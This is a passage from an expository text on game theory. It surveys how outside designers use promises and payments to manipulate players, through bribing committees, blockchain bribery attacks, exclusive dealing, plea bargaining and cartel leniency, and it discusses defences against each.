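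A designer with unlimited money can still fail if a player has private information. In an example from Monderer and Tennenholtz, Row knows which of two situations the players are in, but the designer doesn't. The designer wants Row to choose up in the first situation and down in the second. If Column goes left, then without any rewards Row gets 7 less from up than from down in the first situation, and 1 more in the second. To make up dominant in the first, the designer must promise at least 7 more for up than for down. To make down dominant in the second, it must promise at least 1 more for down than for up. It can't do both, because it can't tell the situations apart and so has to offer the same rewards in each.

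If players choose at random, the designer normally sees the choice but not the odds behind it. But Monderer and Tennenholtz mention a system administrator who runs programs that users submit and can read them, including any simulated coin flips. The administrator can therefore reward a player for using particular odds. A designer with this much access can make any equilibrium dominant for free, including one in which players randomize.

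### When harm is the aim

*Cost and Complexity of Harnessing Games with Payments* (Eidenbenz, Pignolet and colleagues, 2011) extends Monderer and Tennenholtz's model to a malicious designer that wants the players to do as badly as possible and counts the money it spends as a loss.

Their main example extends the prisoner's dilemma. Two bank robbers can stay silent, testify against each other or confess. If both stay silent, each serves one year. If both testify, each serves three. If one testifies and the other stays silent, the one who testifies goes free and the other serves four years. If anyone confesses, both serve four years. Eidenbenz, Oswald and colleagues, in *Manipulation in Games*, give the payoffs as years saved out of four:

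| | Column silent | Column testifies | Column confesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row silent** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 | 0, 0 |
| **Row testifies** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Row confesses** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Testifying is dominant, so each robber serves three years. The police chief then makes another offer. A robber who confesses while the other stays silent will go free and get a share of the loot worth a year in prison. A robber who confesses while the other testifies will get two years off. If both confess, neither gets anything.

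| | Column silent | Column testifies | Column confesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row silent** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **Row testifies** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 2 |
| **Row confesses** | 5, 0 | 2, 0 | 0, 0 |

Confessing is now dominant, so both robbers confess. Together they serve eight years instead of six, and the chief never has to reduce a sentence or share the loot.

The chief could do this harm without giving anything up only because joint confession was already a Nash equilibrium. If one robber confesses, the other gets four years whatever he does, so he can't gain by deviating. Sensible robbers would have avoided this bad equilibrium, since testifying was never worse than confessing and usually better, but the chief's offer reversed that ranking.

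After a small change to the base game, the chief can no longer harm the robbers without giving anything up. Suppose a robber who testifies against a confessor gets one year off. Joint confession is then no longer an equilibrium, and the chief has to take a year off each sentence to bring it about. The robbers serve three years each, the same as without his offer. The hold-out example is more robust in one respect, because a player who is sure that the other will give in strictly prefers to give in too, whereas a robber who is sure that the other will confess has no reason to prefer confessing.

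In the same story, the gangster Al Capone, who employs the robbers, wants to help them. He promises each of them a reward equivalent to one year less in prison if both stay silent, and twice that to a robber who stays silent while the other testifies. Silence then becomes each robber's dominant strategy. The robbers save six years between them instead of two, but Capone has to pay the equivalent of two years. Using rewards to get people out of a prisoner's dilemma always costs something, because joint cooperation, here joint silence, is never an equilibrium of the original game.

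Eidenbenz and colleagues use the term malicious leverage for the harm that a designer can do, net of what it spends. They take the players' total payoff in the worst outcome that undominated strategies can produce in the base game, then subtract both the players' total payoff in the new outcome and twice the designer's payments. The payments count twice because the designer loses the money and the players gain it. If several outcomes are possible after the promises, they use the one least favourable to the designer. If the result is negative, they set the leverage to zero, since the designer would do better to make no promises.

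In the police example, joint testifying is the only undominated outcome of the base game, with a total of 2. Joint confession has a total of 0 and costs nothing to bring about, so the malicious leverage is 2. Causing harm can also be worthwhile when it requires payment. In the harmless game, the total starts at 6. Joint defection has a total of 0 before payments and costs 2 to bring about, so the malicious leverage is 6 − 0 − (2 × 2) = 2.

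By the same measure, the hold-out example has a malicious leverage of zero, even though the promise reduces the players' total from 20 to 2. Neither option is dominated in the base game, so all four outcomes count as possible. The worst outcome, where one player holds out alone, has a total of 1. When both players give in, the total is 2, so the formula gives −1, which counts as zero. Eidenbenz and colleagues prove that malicious leverage is always zero when an outcome the designer wants was already among the undominated ones.

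This baseline makes sense for measuring the harm a designer is guaranteed to add, since players who don't trust each other might have done badly anyway. But people often coordinate on the better equilibrium, and this measure leaves out the harm of taking it away from them. Eidenbenz and colleagues also define a version for players who choose at random among undominated strategies. In that version, the players' average total in the hold-out game is 6 before the designer intervenes, and the designer's leverage is 4. If the players would otherwise have held out together, the loss is 18.

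### Finding the cheapest promises

The designer can easily calculate what a single outcome would cost, because this only requires finding each player's best deviation. Eidenbenz and colleagues give an algorithm that computes the malicious leverage of every outcome in a game. Its running time grows with the number of players times the square of the number of outcomes.

A designer that would accept any of several outcomes can save a lot of money by not settling which one occurs. In one example, each of four acceptable outcomes would cost 11 to bring about on its own, but promises that just keep the players among the four cost 2. The cheapest promises are harder to find, though, because the designer has to decide which acceptable option should dominate each unacceptable one, and the number of combinations grows very quickly.

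Monderer and Tennenholtz claimed that this problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. Eidenbenz and colleagues found an error in the proof. They proved that both the cost and the malicious leverage are hard to compute for a designer that expects players to choose at random among undominated strategies. They could only conjecture that the problem is hard for a designer that plans for the most it might owe. Deng, Tang and Zheng proved this in 2016 for games with six players. *Game Implementation* (Chen, Layegh Khavidaki and colleagues, 2023) showed that the problem is NP-hard even with two players and a designer that can't spend anything. Eidenbenz and colleagues had already shown that if the cost is hard to compute, so is the malicious leverage.

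Chen and colleagues also describe which sets of outcomes cost nothing, and these sets generalize Nash equilibria. So even a designer that accepts a range of outcomes can't get every behaviour for free.

These hardness results offer people little protection. They concern the hardest cases as games grow, while the hold-out example can be solved in a minute with pencil and paper. A designer also doesn't need to find the cheapest promises, only ones it can afford. Complexity is more of an obstacle with large groups. Chen and colleagues show that the problem remains hard even when each player has only two options and is affected by only three others.

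### A fee for leaving the game alone

A designer may care about money instead of the outcome. Monderer and Tennenholtz point to earlier examples similar to theirs, including one in Spiegler's *Extracting Interaction-Created Surplus* (2000). That paper is about third parties that take some of what others gain by dealing with each other. A third party can do this by making people pay it not to change their game.

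Ramírez, Kolumbus and colleagues (2023), in *Game Manipulators*, work through such a scheme in this base game:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 4, 14 | 9, 13 |
| **Bottom** | 5, 6 | 10, 10 |

Bottom is dominant for Row. Column expects this and goes right, so each player gets 10. An outsider then tells Row: give me 3, or I will pay you 2 whenever you play Top. If Row accepts, Row's payoffs all fall by 3:

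| Row accepts | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1, 14 | 6, 13 |
| **Bottom** | 2, 6 | 7, 10 |

Bottom is still dominant and Column still goes right. Row gets 7, Column gets 10 and the outsider gets 3. If Row declines, the payment for Top applies:

| Row declines | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 6, 14 | 11, 13 |
| **Bottom** | 5, 6 | 10, 10 |

Top is now dominant for Row. Column expects this and goes left, which pays Column 14 rather than 13. Row gets 6, including the outsider's 2. Row would rather pay 3 and get 7, so in the subgame-perfect equilibrium Row accepts, paying to avoid receiving money. The offer of 2 harms Row because Column knows Row will take it and responds in a way that lowers Row's payoff by more than 2.

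A smaller reward would be a better threat. Any reward above 1 makes Top dominant, and the less Row gets by refusing to pay, the more Row will pay. The outsider can charge almost 4 with a reward of 2, and almost 5 with a reward just above 1. A reward of 6 or more would leave Row at least as well off as in the base game, so Row would have no reason to pay.

Unlike the designer in the hold-out example, this outsider has to pay 2 to carry out its threat if Row declines and plays Top. At that point it would rather keep the 2, and if Row expects this, the threat won't work. Ramírez and colleagues therefore assume that offers are binding and that everyone knows about them. For example, the outsider could deposit the money with a notary or use a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that makes the payment automatically.

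Ramírez and colleagues also simulated players who learn by trial and error, using a standard algorithm that gives more weight to strategies that have earned high payoffs. These players didn't settle on the predicted equilibrium. Row learned to decline the offer and play Top, and Column learned to go left when Row declined. The outsider lost 2 and would have done better to make no offer.

Row drifts towards declining early in learning because declining gives a higher average payoff before Column has learned how to respond. Column has four plans, each combining left or right after Row accepts with left or right after Row declines. Averaged over these plans, declining and playing Top gives Row 8.5, while accepting and playing Bottom gives 4.5. Once Row always declines, Column's choice after an acceptance no longer affects anyone's payoff, so Column has no incentive to learn to go right there.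 Row would go back to accepting only if Column were more than 80% likely to go right after an acceptance.

This is a Nash equilibrium of the larger game, but not a subgame-perfect one. Row settles for 6 when it could get 7 if Column replied reasonably. The simulation used one base game and simple learners, so it is weak evidence about how people or advanced AI systems would respond. But it shows that an outsider can lose money on a threat that backward induction predicts will work.

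Even perfectly rational players can defeat the scheme if they can make offers to each other. Suppose Row makes a binding promise to decline and then pay Column 2 for going right. After Row declines, the payoffs become:

| Row declines and pays Column 2 for Right | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 6, 14 | 9, 15 |
| **Bottom** | 5, 6 | 8, 12 |

Top is dominant for Row, and Right is dominant for Column. Row gets 9 instead of 7, Column gets 15 instead of 10, and the outsider pays 2. In effect, the players used the outsider's money to pay for their own agreement. The simulated learners also reached this solution.

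Other outsiders also threaten the first one. In another version, a second outsider demands 2 from the first. If the first refuses, the second will pay 2 to Column for going right if Row declines. Row would then get 11 by declining, so it would pay the first outsider nothing. The first outsider does better to pay 2 out of its fee of 3 and keep 1.

### Game mining

The outsider above collects a fee by threatening to change the game. It can also sell a player a contract that changes the game in that player's favour. *Game Mining* (Bono and Wolpert, 2024) studies outsiders, called game miners, who profit from contracts that make payments depend on the game's outcome.

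In their first example, a little-known phone maker called Anonymous and an established one called Brandname each choose high or low output. The payoffs are in millions of dollars, with Anonymous as the row player:

| | Brandname high | Brandname low |
|---|---|---|
| **Anonymous high** | 1, 0.5 | 2, 0 |
| **Anonymous low** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

High output is dominant for Anonymous, so Brandname also chooses high output, and Anonymous gets 1. Anonymous would do better if Brandname chose low output, but Brandname will do that only if Anonymous is at least one-third likely to choose low output too.

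A miner offers Anonymous a contract that Brandname can see. Anonymous pays $1.5 million up front. It gets back nothing if both choose high output, $1.01 million if only Anonymous does, $1.5 million if only Brandname does, and $2 million if both choose low output. If Brandname chooses low output, Anonymous now gets $1.51 million from high output and $1.5 million from low output. These payoffs are so close that a small chance of Brandname choosing high output makes Anonymous willing to randomize. In the only equilibrium, Anonymous chooses high output two-thirds of the time and Brandname almost always chooses low output. Anonymous gets about $1.5 million and the miner about $160,000. Brandname's payoff falls from $500,000 to about $333,000.

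The contract has to be binding and visible, since Brandname changes its output only because it knows what Anonymous will gain and lose. Brandname's best choice must also depend on what Anonymous does. Bono and Wolpert prove that if one player has a strictly dominant strategy, a miner who contracts only with the other player can't make a deal that benefits them both. The player with the dominant strategy will use it anyway, so the contract creates no gain for the miner and the other player to share. A miner therefore can't make this kind of deal with just one player in a prisoner's dilemma.

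It can still profit by contracting with both sides. Bono and Wolpert give this base game, in which each player has three options:

| | Column x | Column y | Column z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row x** | 5, 5 | 1, 5 | 1, 6 |
| **Row y** | 5, 1 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| **Row z** | 6, 1 | 2, 2 | 3, 3 |

Option z is strictly dominant for both players, so each gets 3. The miner offers each player a contract that requires payments to the miner in some outcomes and provides payments from the miner in others. A Row who signs has the following payoffs, and a Column who signs has the mirror image of them:

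| Row's payoff after signing | Column x | Column y | Column z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row x** | 2.01 | 3 | 1 |
| **Row y** | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| **Row z** | 2 | 1.5 | 3 |

If only Row signs, Column still plays z. Row replies with y and gets 5, of which 3 comes from the miner, and Column gets 2. If both sign, neither has any reason to play z, and x is then best against either remaining option. Both play x, which is worth 5 to each of them, but each owes the miner 2.99 and keeps 2.01. The decision whether to sign is therefore a game of its own:

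| | Column signs | Column refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Row signs** | 2.01, 2.01 | 5, 2 |
| **Row refuses** | 2, 5 | 3, 3 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Signing yields a player 5 instead of 3 if the other refuses, and 2.01 instead of 2 if the other signs. Both therefore sign, and each gets 2.01 instead of the 3 they would have got if both had refused. The miner's contracts raise the total value of the outcome from 6 to 10, but the miner takes 5.98 of that, so the players' combined share falls from 6 to 4.02.

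As in the hold-out example, the miner relies on a generous promise that it doesn't expect to have to fulfill. It would lose 3 if exactly one player signed and earn nothing if both refused. If both players could commit to refusing, they would each keep their 3. The miner also has to see what both players choose, because the payments depend on both choices.

The miner's profit is limited because each player will sign only if signing gives them at least as much as refusing while the other signs. A player who refuses can still choose the best reply to whatever the other does, which guarantees them a minimum payoff. Bono and Wolpert therefore show that the miner can't earn more than the highest total payoff in the base game minus the two players' minimum payoffs. In this example, the highest total is 10 and each player's minimum is 2, so the miner can earn at most 6, and it gets within 0.02 of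 that.

Players can also end up worse off when they make the offers themselves. In another of Bono and Wolpert's examples, both players get 0 without a miner. The miner will accept a contract from only one of them. That player can reach an outcome worth 2 before paying the miner, and the contract leaves the other player with −1. Each player will therefore pay up to 3 to avoid being the one whose contract is rejected. Competition drives the price up to 3, so the winner also ends up with −1 and the miner earns 3. Both players would do better if they could enforce an agreement not to approach the miner.

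Bono and Wolpert ask why game miners aren't causing havoc in real markets if basic game theory allows them to profit. They doubt that most real games leave miners no profit, since even games with dominant strategies can be profitable to mine. They suggest that the calculations may be too difficult, the time too short, the contracts illegal, or the payoffs and likely responses too uncertain, but they leave the question open. A capable AI might do the calculations fast enough, but the players could still make a contract with each other first.

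## Setting many people against one another

The hold-out promise cost nothing because neither person could gain by being the only one to resist. The same is usually true in a large group, since one person's refusal rarely changes the result. Each member may then sell their cooperation for very little, even if the group loses a great deal. *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2004) applies this to committees. In its example, a developer wants to buy a green area that three neighbours own together, on terms that would leave each much worse off. Two of the three votes are enough to approve the sale, and the developer can get them for pennies.

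### Bribes for decisive votes

Suppose five people vote on a measure that needs three votes to pass. Each of them loses 10 if it passes and nothing if it fails. Without bribes, voting no is dominant, because a voter's choice matters only when exactly two of the others vote yes, and a no then prevents the loss. A briber now promises to pay each yes voter 11 if exactly three people vote yes, and 1 otherwise. The table shows what one voter gets:

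| Yes votes among the other four | Voting no | Voting yes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | −10 + 11 = 1 |
| 3 | −10 | −10 + 1 = −9 |
| 4 | −10 | −10 + 1 = −9 |

Voting yes is better by 1 in every row, so all five voters vote yes and the measure passes. The briber pays 5 in total and doesn't owe anyone the 11, because with five yes votes no single vote decides the result. Together, the voters lose 50 and get 5 back.

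Dal Bó calls the result a multilateral prisoner's dilemma. Agreeing beforehand to vote no doesn't help the voters, since each would still gain 1 by breaking the agreement. The small payment isn't essential. If the briber pays only when exactly three vote yes, voting yes is still never worse than voting no and is better in the middle row. This fits the cost formula for promises, since nobody can gain by being the only one to switch when all five vote yes.

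The briber pays less if it buys more votes than it needs. If it makes the offer to only three voters, all three are decisive and it owes 33, but if it makes the same offer to four, none is decisive and it owes 4. Voters who refuse on principle are therefore a risk to the briber. One refusal makes no difference, but two make the vote exactly three to two, and the bill rises from 5 to 33.

A single decision-maker who would lose 10 from the measure would not agree to it for less than 10. A committee of five people with the same preferences agrees for a total of 5, or for almost nothing if the briber offers each member a penny instead of 1. The measure can therefore pass even if it is worth far less to the briber than the voters lose from it.

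Dal Bó offers this as one explanation for why lobbying gets some interest groups political favours worth vastly more than they spend. He cites American data in which the average ratio of benefits to spending is around 10,000. That is weak support for the theory, because a high ratio doesn't show that anybody promised to reward decisive votes, and influence could be cheap for many other reasons.

A briber can profit from there being several voters even without paying decisive voters more. *Buying voters* (2024) analyses a three-member committee in which each member privately knows their own loss from the measure, which can be anything from 0 to 1. Two votes pass it, and the briber pays a flat sum for each yes. A member's yes vote changes the outcome only if exactly one of the other two votes yes, so each member compares the bribe with their loss multiplied by the chance of that. If the others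 accept whenever their own losses are below two-thirds, for example, that chance is 4/9, and a member whose loss is two-thirds needs a bribe of 8/27, or about 0.30. No other cutoff requires a higher bribe, so if the briber pays slightly more than this, everyone votes yes in the only equilibrium. The briber spends about 0.89 in total, while the members' combined loss averages 1.5. Unlike the five-voter scheme, this one depends on what each member expects the others to do.

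### How committees can protect themselves

Requiring unanimity defeats the scheme, because every yes vote is then decisive and the briber has to pay each of the five voters more than 10, or over 50 in total. Requiring four votes out of five doesn't help if all five voters will take bribes, because the briber can buy all five and again nobody is decisive. But if one voter is known to be incorruptible, a four-vote requirement makes each of the other four decisive, and the price is 40.

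A secret ballot also makes bribery more expensive. If the briber can see only whether the measure passed, it can't single out decisive votes. Dal Bó shows that it then has to compensate a full majority, which in the five-voter example means paying three people slightly more than 10 each. Banning payments that depend on how other people vote would have the same effect. The briber could still offer a flat sum for each yes vote, but it would again have to pay just over 30 in total to make voting yes the dominant strategy for three voters.

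Secret voting gives less protection if the briber learns the vote count. Dal Bó found complicated schemes, based on the number of yes votes, that could still produce a unanimous yes for negligible bribes. These schemes don't make voting yes a dominant strategy, so each voter has to know what the briber has offered the others. To rig a general election this way, the briber would probably have to advertise the bribes in the mass media.

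An advantage of public voting is that members may feel ashamed of their votes or lose their seats over them. Suppose each of the five loses 2 by voting yes, whatever the result. An offer of 1 for a vote that isn't decisive is then too small, and the briber has to pay at least four people slightly more than 2 each. The total is just over 8, compared with almost nothing if members had no such personal loss and 30 if the vote were secret. In Dal Bó's three-member committee, bribing a public vote is as expensive as bribing a secret one only if a member's personal loss from voting yes is at least twice the loss from the measure itself. Public votes also let constituents remove the members who took bribes and keep the others. Dal Bó concludes that citizens should vote in secret, while legislators should vote in public if their constituents are well informed and hold them to account.

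Making a promise can make people less willing to sell their votes. Hicken, Leider and colleagues (2014) ran a field experiment in which they invited voters to promise not to take money for their votes. Most agreed, and the promise reduced vote-selling by 10.9 percentage points in the election with the smallest payments. It had less effect where the payments were larger. These were ordinary bribes, with no bonus for decisive votes. But this kind of reluctance should be especially effective against a scheme that relies on tiny payments to people who don't expect to be decisive, since someone who would need more than 2 to overcome it would refuse an offer of 1.

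The voters can also fine one another for voting yes. A fine has the same effect on the briber's costs as shame does, and the voters can choose its size. With a fine of 12.5, the cheapest way to pass the measure is to pay four people just over 12.5 each. The briber must then spend 50, the voters' entire loss, so it will go ahead only if the measure is worth at least that much to it. But the voters need money and a way to enforce the fine. Dal Bó suggests that political parties partly serve this purpose, because party discipline makes deals among legislators credible.

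If fines are impossible, the committee can give itself the right to change its voting rule after hearing the offers. Suppose the members vote in secret on whether to require unanimity before they vote on the measure. The briber can no longer get the measure for nothing, but how much it costs depends on how easily the members can change the rule. If all five have to agree to the change, the briber can block it by fully compensating one member, which costs about 10. If three have to agree, blocking it costs about 30. If any one member can demand unanimity, the briber has to pay 50, but then every member can veto anything the committee does. Dal Bó points out that such a committee could hardly function if its members disagreed about ordinary business.

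### Insuring people against the attack's failure

A similar bribe appears in the design of blockchains, which are shared records that many computers maintain without a central authority. *The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015) describes an attack that Andrew Miller devised against a system called SchellingCoin. Users of the system vote 0 or 1 on whether a statement is true, and those who vote with the majority get a reward. Each user therefore has a reason to vote the way they expect the others to vote, even if they expect the others to lie.

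Suppose the reward is 10 and the honest answer is 0. The attacker makes a binding promise to pay 11 to everyone who votes 1, but only if the majority votes 0.

| | Most others vote 0 | Most others vote 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **You vote 0** | 10 | 0 |
| **You vote 1** | 11 | 10 |

Voting 1 is now better in both columns. If everyone votes 1, the attack succeeds and the attacker pays nothing. As Buterin puts it, the attacker takes on the risk of failure, so even a user who is convinced the attack will fail has reason to join it.

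This attacker promises large sums if the attack fails, and the vote buyer promises them if the majority is exactly one. Neither expects that condition to be met. The games differ in who gets hurt. SchellingCoin users still earn 10 each when they all lie, so they are not in a prisoner's dilemma with one another. Their lies hurt whoever relies on the answer, and hurt the users themselves only if they suffer when the system loses credibility.

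A commenter on DanielVarga's forum post *The P + epsilon Attack (Precommitment in cryptoeconomics)* (2015) doubted that voting 1 was dominant, because a dominant strategy seemed to imply a single equilibrium. The table leaves out the case in which the others are evenly split. With five users, if two of the other four vote 1, your vote decides the majority and you get 10 either way. Voting 1 is therefore still dominant, but it isn't strictly better in every case, and other equilibria remain. In one of them, three users vote 0 and two vote 1, so the honest answer wins. The two dissenters get 11 each, and nobody can gain by switching.

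Buterin considered a defence of roughly this kind, in which users coordinate so that a bare majority votes honestly and the rest collect the bribe. He doubted that it would work, because users who choose at random can't be sure of producing the exact split, and each would do better by always voting 1. He preferred to require large deposits and to take more of the losing side's deposits when the vote is closer. The attacker still pays nothing if it succeeds, but it has to prove that it could pay bribes larger than the deposits.

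The same logic threatens Bitcoin, where computers called miners compete to extend the record. Miners earn a reward only if their version becomes the accepted one. The reward was 25 bitcoins when Buterin wrote. An attacker could promise that if its version lost, it would pay 25.01 bitcoins to anyone who had worked on it. Buterin conceded that Bitcoin had survived despite this flaw, perhaps because enough miners were altruistic that attackers couldn't be sure of succeeding.

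Later work makes the attack look more practical. *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks* (2023) models miners who can change sides as an attack unfolds, and finds that well-structured bribery is cheap and succeeds with high probability. *Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain?* (2025) presents working smart contracts for bribing the participants who run Ethereum, another large blockchain. One buys votes for a competing version of the record, another pays participants to leave, and a third pays them to bias the system's random numbers. The contracts show that these bribes are technically feasible, but they don't show whether participants would accept them.

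### Buying some people to trap the rest

An outsider can also offer different people different deals. *Divide and Conquer* (Posner, Spier and Vermeule, 2009) classifies the ways an outsider who would be harmed by a group's cooperation can prevent it. It distinguishes groups in a stag hunt from groups in a prisoner's dilemma that repeats with no fixed end. In either game, the outsider can sabotage communication, pay bribes or impose penalties.

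In the repeated dilemma, a bribe has to outweigh the value of future cooperation. Suppose the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, and after each round there is a 60% chance of another. Two people who always cooperate can expect to play 2.5 rounds and get 7.5 each. If defection ends cooperation for good, a person who defects in the first round gets 5 and then expects 1.5 more rounds at 1 each, for a total of only 6.5, so both cooperate. If an outsider promises 2 extra to anyone who defects against a cooperator, defecting yields 8.5. Steady cooperation is no longer an equilibrium, and if both defect throughout, each expects only 2.5 and the outsider pays nothing.

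In a stag hunt, the outsider may need to pay off only some of the players. Economists have studied this as exclusive dealing, in which a seller pays customers to promise not to buy from anyone else. Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley modeled this in 1991, and Segal and Whinston revisited the model in 2000. A rival with a better product or price will enter the market only if enough customers are free to switch, so each customer who signs makes entry less likely for all of them.

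Suppose there are two customers, and the rival needs both. Each would gain 10 if the rival entered, and the established seller offers each 1 to sign. This is the hold-out game before the outsider changed it, so if the customers trust each other, both refuse.

Now the seller offers 11 to one customer and nothing to the other. The first customer signs, since refusing would bring at most 10. The rival stays away, and the second customer gets nothing. The seller has spent 11 to prevent gains of 20. With more customers, the seller may have to pay only a small part of the group. If the rival needs eight of ten customers, the seller can keep the rival out by paying three of them 11 each, spending 33 while the group forgoes 100.

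Approaching customers in turn can be even cheaper. Suppose keeping the rival out is worth more than 11 to the seller, and the seller approaches one of the two customers first. If that customer refuses, the seller will offer 11 to the second, who will accept, and the first will get nothing. The first customer can foresee this and so should sign for a penny, in which case the second never gets an offer. Dal Bó describes his vote-buying scheme as consistent with a more general model by Segal, in which an outsider exploits how each person's contract affects the others.

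The same tactic works against people who share the cost of a lawsuit. Che and Spier (2008), in *Exploiting Plaintiffs Through Settlement*, study one defendant facing several plaintiffs when litigation has fixed costs. Suppose two plaintiffs have claims worth 10 each, and a trial costs them 12 in total whether one or both sue. Together they would gain 8, or 4 each, but one suing alone would lose 2. If the defendant offers one of them slightly more than 4, that plaintiff settles and the other drops the case. The defendant has then ended claims worth 20 for slightly more than 4.

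Che and Spier find that the problem gets worse as the number of plaintiffs grows. With ten claims of 10 and a fixed cost of 92, the plaintiffs would again gain 8 together, but each one's share is only 0.8, and nine of them cannot profitably sue without the tenth. The defendant can therefore end the case by paying one person slightly more than 0.8. Che and Spier also find that payments among the plaintiffs can help. If the ten agree in advance to share everything any of them receives, an offer of 0.9 to one gives each of them only 0.09, so nobody wants to accept it.

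### Exclusion in the laboratory

Economists have tested exclusive contracts in experiments where people play buyers and sellers for money. In *Naked Exclusion*, Landeo and Spier (2008) varied whether the seller could make buyers different offers and whether buyers could send each other non-binding messages before deciding.

Communication among buyers protected them only when the seller had to treat them equally. In that case, buyers who could talk agreed less often to contracts that kept the rival out, and sellers offered them better terms. This fits the theory, since reassurance helps in a stag hunt. When the seller could make unequal offers, communication made exclusion more frequent, and sellers turned to divide-and-conquer offers more often.

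In another comparison, Landeo and Spier found significantly more exclusion when the seller chose the buyers' payoffs than when the payoffs were fixed in advance. If buyers resented the seller's visible manipulation, their resentment was too weak to protect them. In *Exclusive Dealing and Market Foreclosure* (2012), Landeo and Spier added a fourth participant to play the potential rival and found the same effect. The rival has good reason to help the buyers, since the scheme is meant to keep the rival out. In this game, messages between the rival and the buyers were enough to help the buyers coordinate on letting the rival in.

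Approaching buyers one at a time also worked, but it cost more than the theory predicts. In *Naked exclusion in the lab*, Boone, Müller and Suetens found that sellers who made offers in sequence excluded the rival significantly more often than those who made them simultaneously. By the reasoning above, the first buyer would have accepted a penny, but sellers had to pay substantial sums because buyers were more likely to accept higher payments. People who reject insultingly low offers thus make themselves more expensive to exploit, even if they don't coordinate with anyone.

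The evidence on secret offers is mixed. Landeo and Spier found that secrecy reduced the seller's power to exclude. In *Naked exclusion*, Boone and colleagues found that the freedom to treat buyers differently increased exclusion only when offers were both sequential and secret. The two studies made different comparisons, so both results can be right, but they give no simple rule about whether making offers public helps the targets.

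Repeating the game may not protect people either. *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction* (Cason and Mui, 2012) shows in theory that repetition can do little to deter a leader who takes wealth from some people and shares part of it with others to buy their support.

### One trial for a hundred defendants

The prosecutor in the original story had enough resources to try both prisoners, but real prosecutors usually have far more cases than they can take to trial. In *The Prisoners' (Plea Bargain) Dilemma*, Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar (2010) ask why so many defendants accept harsh plea bargains when most would never face trial if they all refused. They compare the prosecutor to a gunman with one bullet who gets a battalion of unarmed soldiers to surrender. The soldiers could overpower him with at most one casualty, but he threatens to shoot whoever charges first.

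Suppose a hundred defendants would each get ten years at trial, but the prosecutor can hold only one trial. She offers each defendant eight years for a guilty plea. If all refuse and she picks one at random to try, each faces an average of a tenth of a year in prison, compared with eight years each, or 800 in total, if all plead guilty.

When the prosecutor picks at random among those who refuse, the defendants are in something like a stag hunt. A person who refuses alone gets ten years, but if even one other person refuses, the expected sentence is five years or less, which is better than eight. Each defendant therefore only has to trust that at least one other person will refuse.

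The prosecutor can remove this possibility by publishing a list of priorities. The defendant at the top knows that refusing means a trial and ten years, so she pleads guilty. The prosecutor can still hold one trial, so the second defendant, now at the top, reasons the same way, and so does everyone after him. All hundred plead guilty, and the prosecutor never has to hold the trial.

Strictly speaking, this is not a prisoner's dilemma, because pleading guilty is dominant only for the first defendant. The second would do better by refusing if the first refused, because the prosecutor would then have used up her only trial. The scheme depends on each defendant expecting those above them to plead guilty. Joint refusal also wouldn't benefit everyone. The first defendant would serve ten years instead of eight, so she has no reason to join a pact. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar use this to explain why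 it wouldn't help to have defendants sign forms promising to refuse any plea. Those at the top would not sign, those just below would then become the top and not sign either, and so on down the group.

In principle, the others could pay the first defendant to go to trial. She would lose two years, while the other ninety-nine would save eight years each. But defendants mostly don't know one another, and the prosecutor can start bargaining before filing charges. No court would enforce such an agreement either. Even criminal gangs struggle to punish members who plead guilty, since a member can hide the decision.

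Public defenders, the state-funded lawyers who represent many defendants at once, are better placed to organise a joint refusal, and have sometimes done so. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar cite a New York defender who recalled prosecutors starting to treat forgery as a worse crime than robbery. Forgery defendants stopped pleading guilty to felonies, and the prosecutors soon gave way. A Manhattan prosecutor disagreed, predicting that a few stiff sentences would quickly end any such strike. These are recollections from interviews and don't show how often strikes succeed. A lawyer who keeps a strike going also has to sacrifice some clients for the others, which conflicts with the duty of loyalty to each.

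The list works only if defendants know where they stand on it. Prosecutors can often order it by the seriousness of the charge, since a murder suspect knows he ranks above a thief. If the order is unclear, some defendants may hold out, and the prosecutor needs more trials to make her threats believable. A reputation for toughness can't replace those trials when everyone knows she lacks the resources for them.

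The example shows that plea bargaining can hurt defendants when resources for trials are scarce, because most of them would otherwise face no trial at all. This contradicts the argument that plea bargaining can only help defendants because it gives them another option. But Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar don't conclude that defendants would gain from abolishing it. Without guilty pleas, governments would probably pay for more trials or make them cheaper, and the prosecutor might no longer be limited to one trial.

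### Dividing a cartel

Whether such tactics do harm depends on what the group would do if it cooperated. Posner and colleagues discuss when dividing a group makes society better off, and antitrust law is one of their applications. A cartel is a group of firms that agree to keep prices high, so its customers gain when its members turn against one another.

Suppose two firms have each made 10 by fixing prices. The authorities have a 10% chance of finding the evidence without help, and the fine is 30. If both firms stay silent, each expects 7. A firm that confesses pays the fine and ends up with −20, so neither confesses. Under a leniency programme, the first firm to confess pays no fine. If both rush to confess, each has an even chance of being first.

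| | Column silent | Column confesses |
|---|---|---|
| **Row silent** | 7, 7 | −20, 10 |
| **Row confesses** | 10, −20 | −5, −5 |

Confessing is now each firm's dominant strategy, and the firms are in a prisoner's dilemma that someone deliberately created. If they foresee this before they fix prices, each expects to lose 5 by joining the cartel, so they have reason not to form it.

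## What extreme payoffs change

If every amount in the cartel example were a million times larger, the firms would face the same game. Multiplying all of a player's payoffs by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, doesn't change that player's preferences. A prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 is therefore the same game as one with 5,000, 3,000, 1,000 and 0, or one with −995, −997, −999 and −1,000. An AI that took 1,000 from people whatever they did would make them much worse off, but it wouldn't give them a new reason to defect.

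These changes preserve the ratios between the gaps. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player gains 2 by defecting on a cooperator, and each player loses 2 when joint defection replaces joint cooperation. Those two gaps stay equal under any such rescaling. In a single round, defection is dominant whatever the ratios are, but the ratios matter when people play repeatedly, doubt each other or can share what they get.

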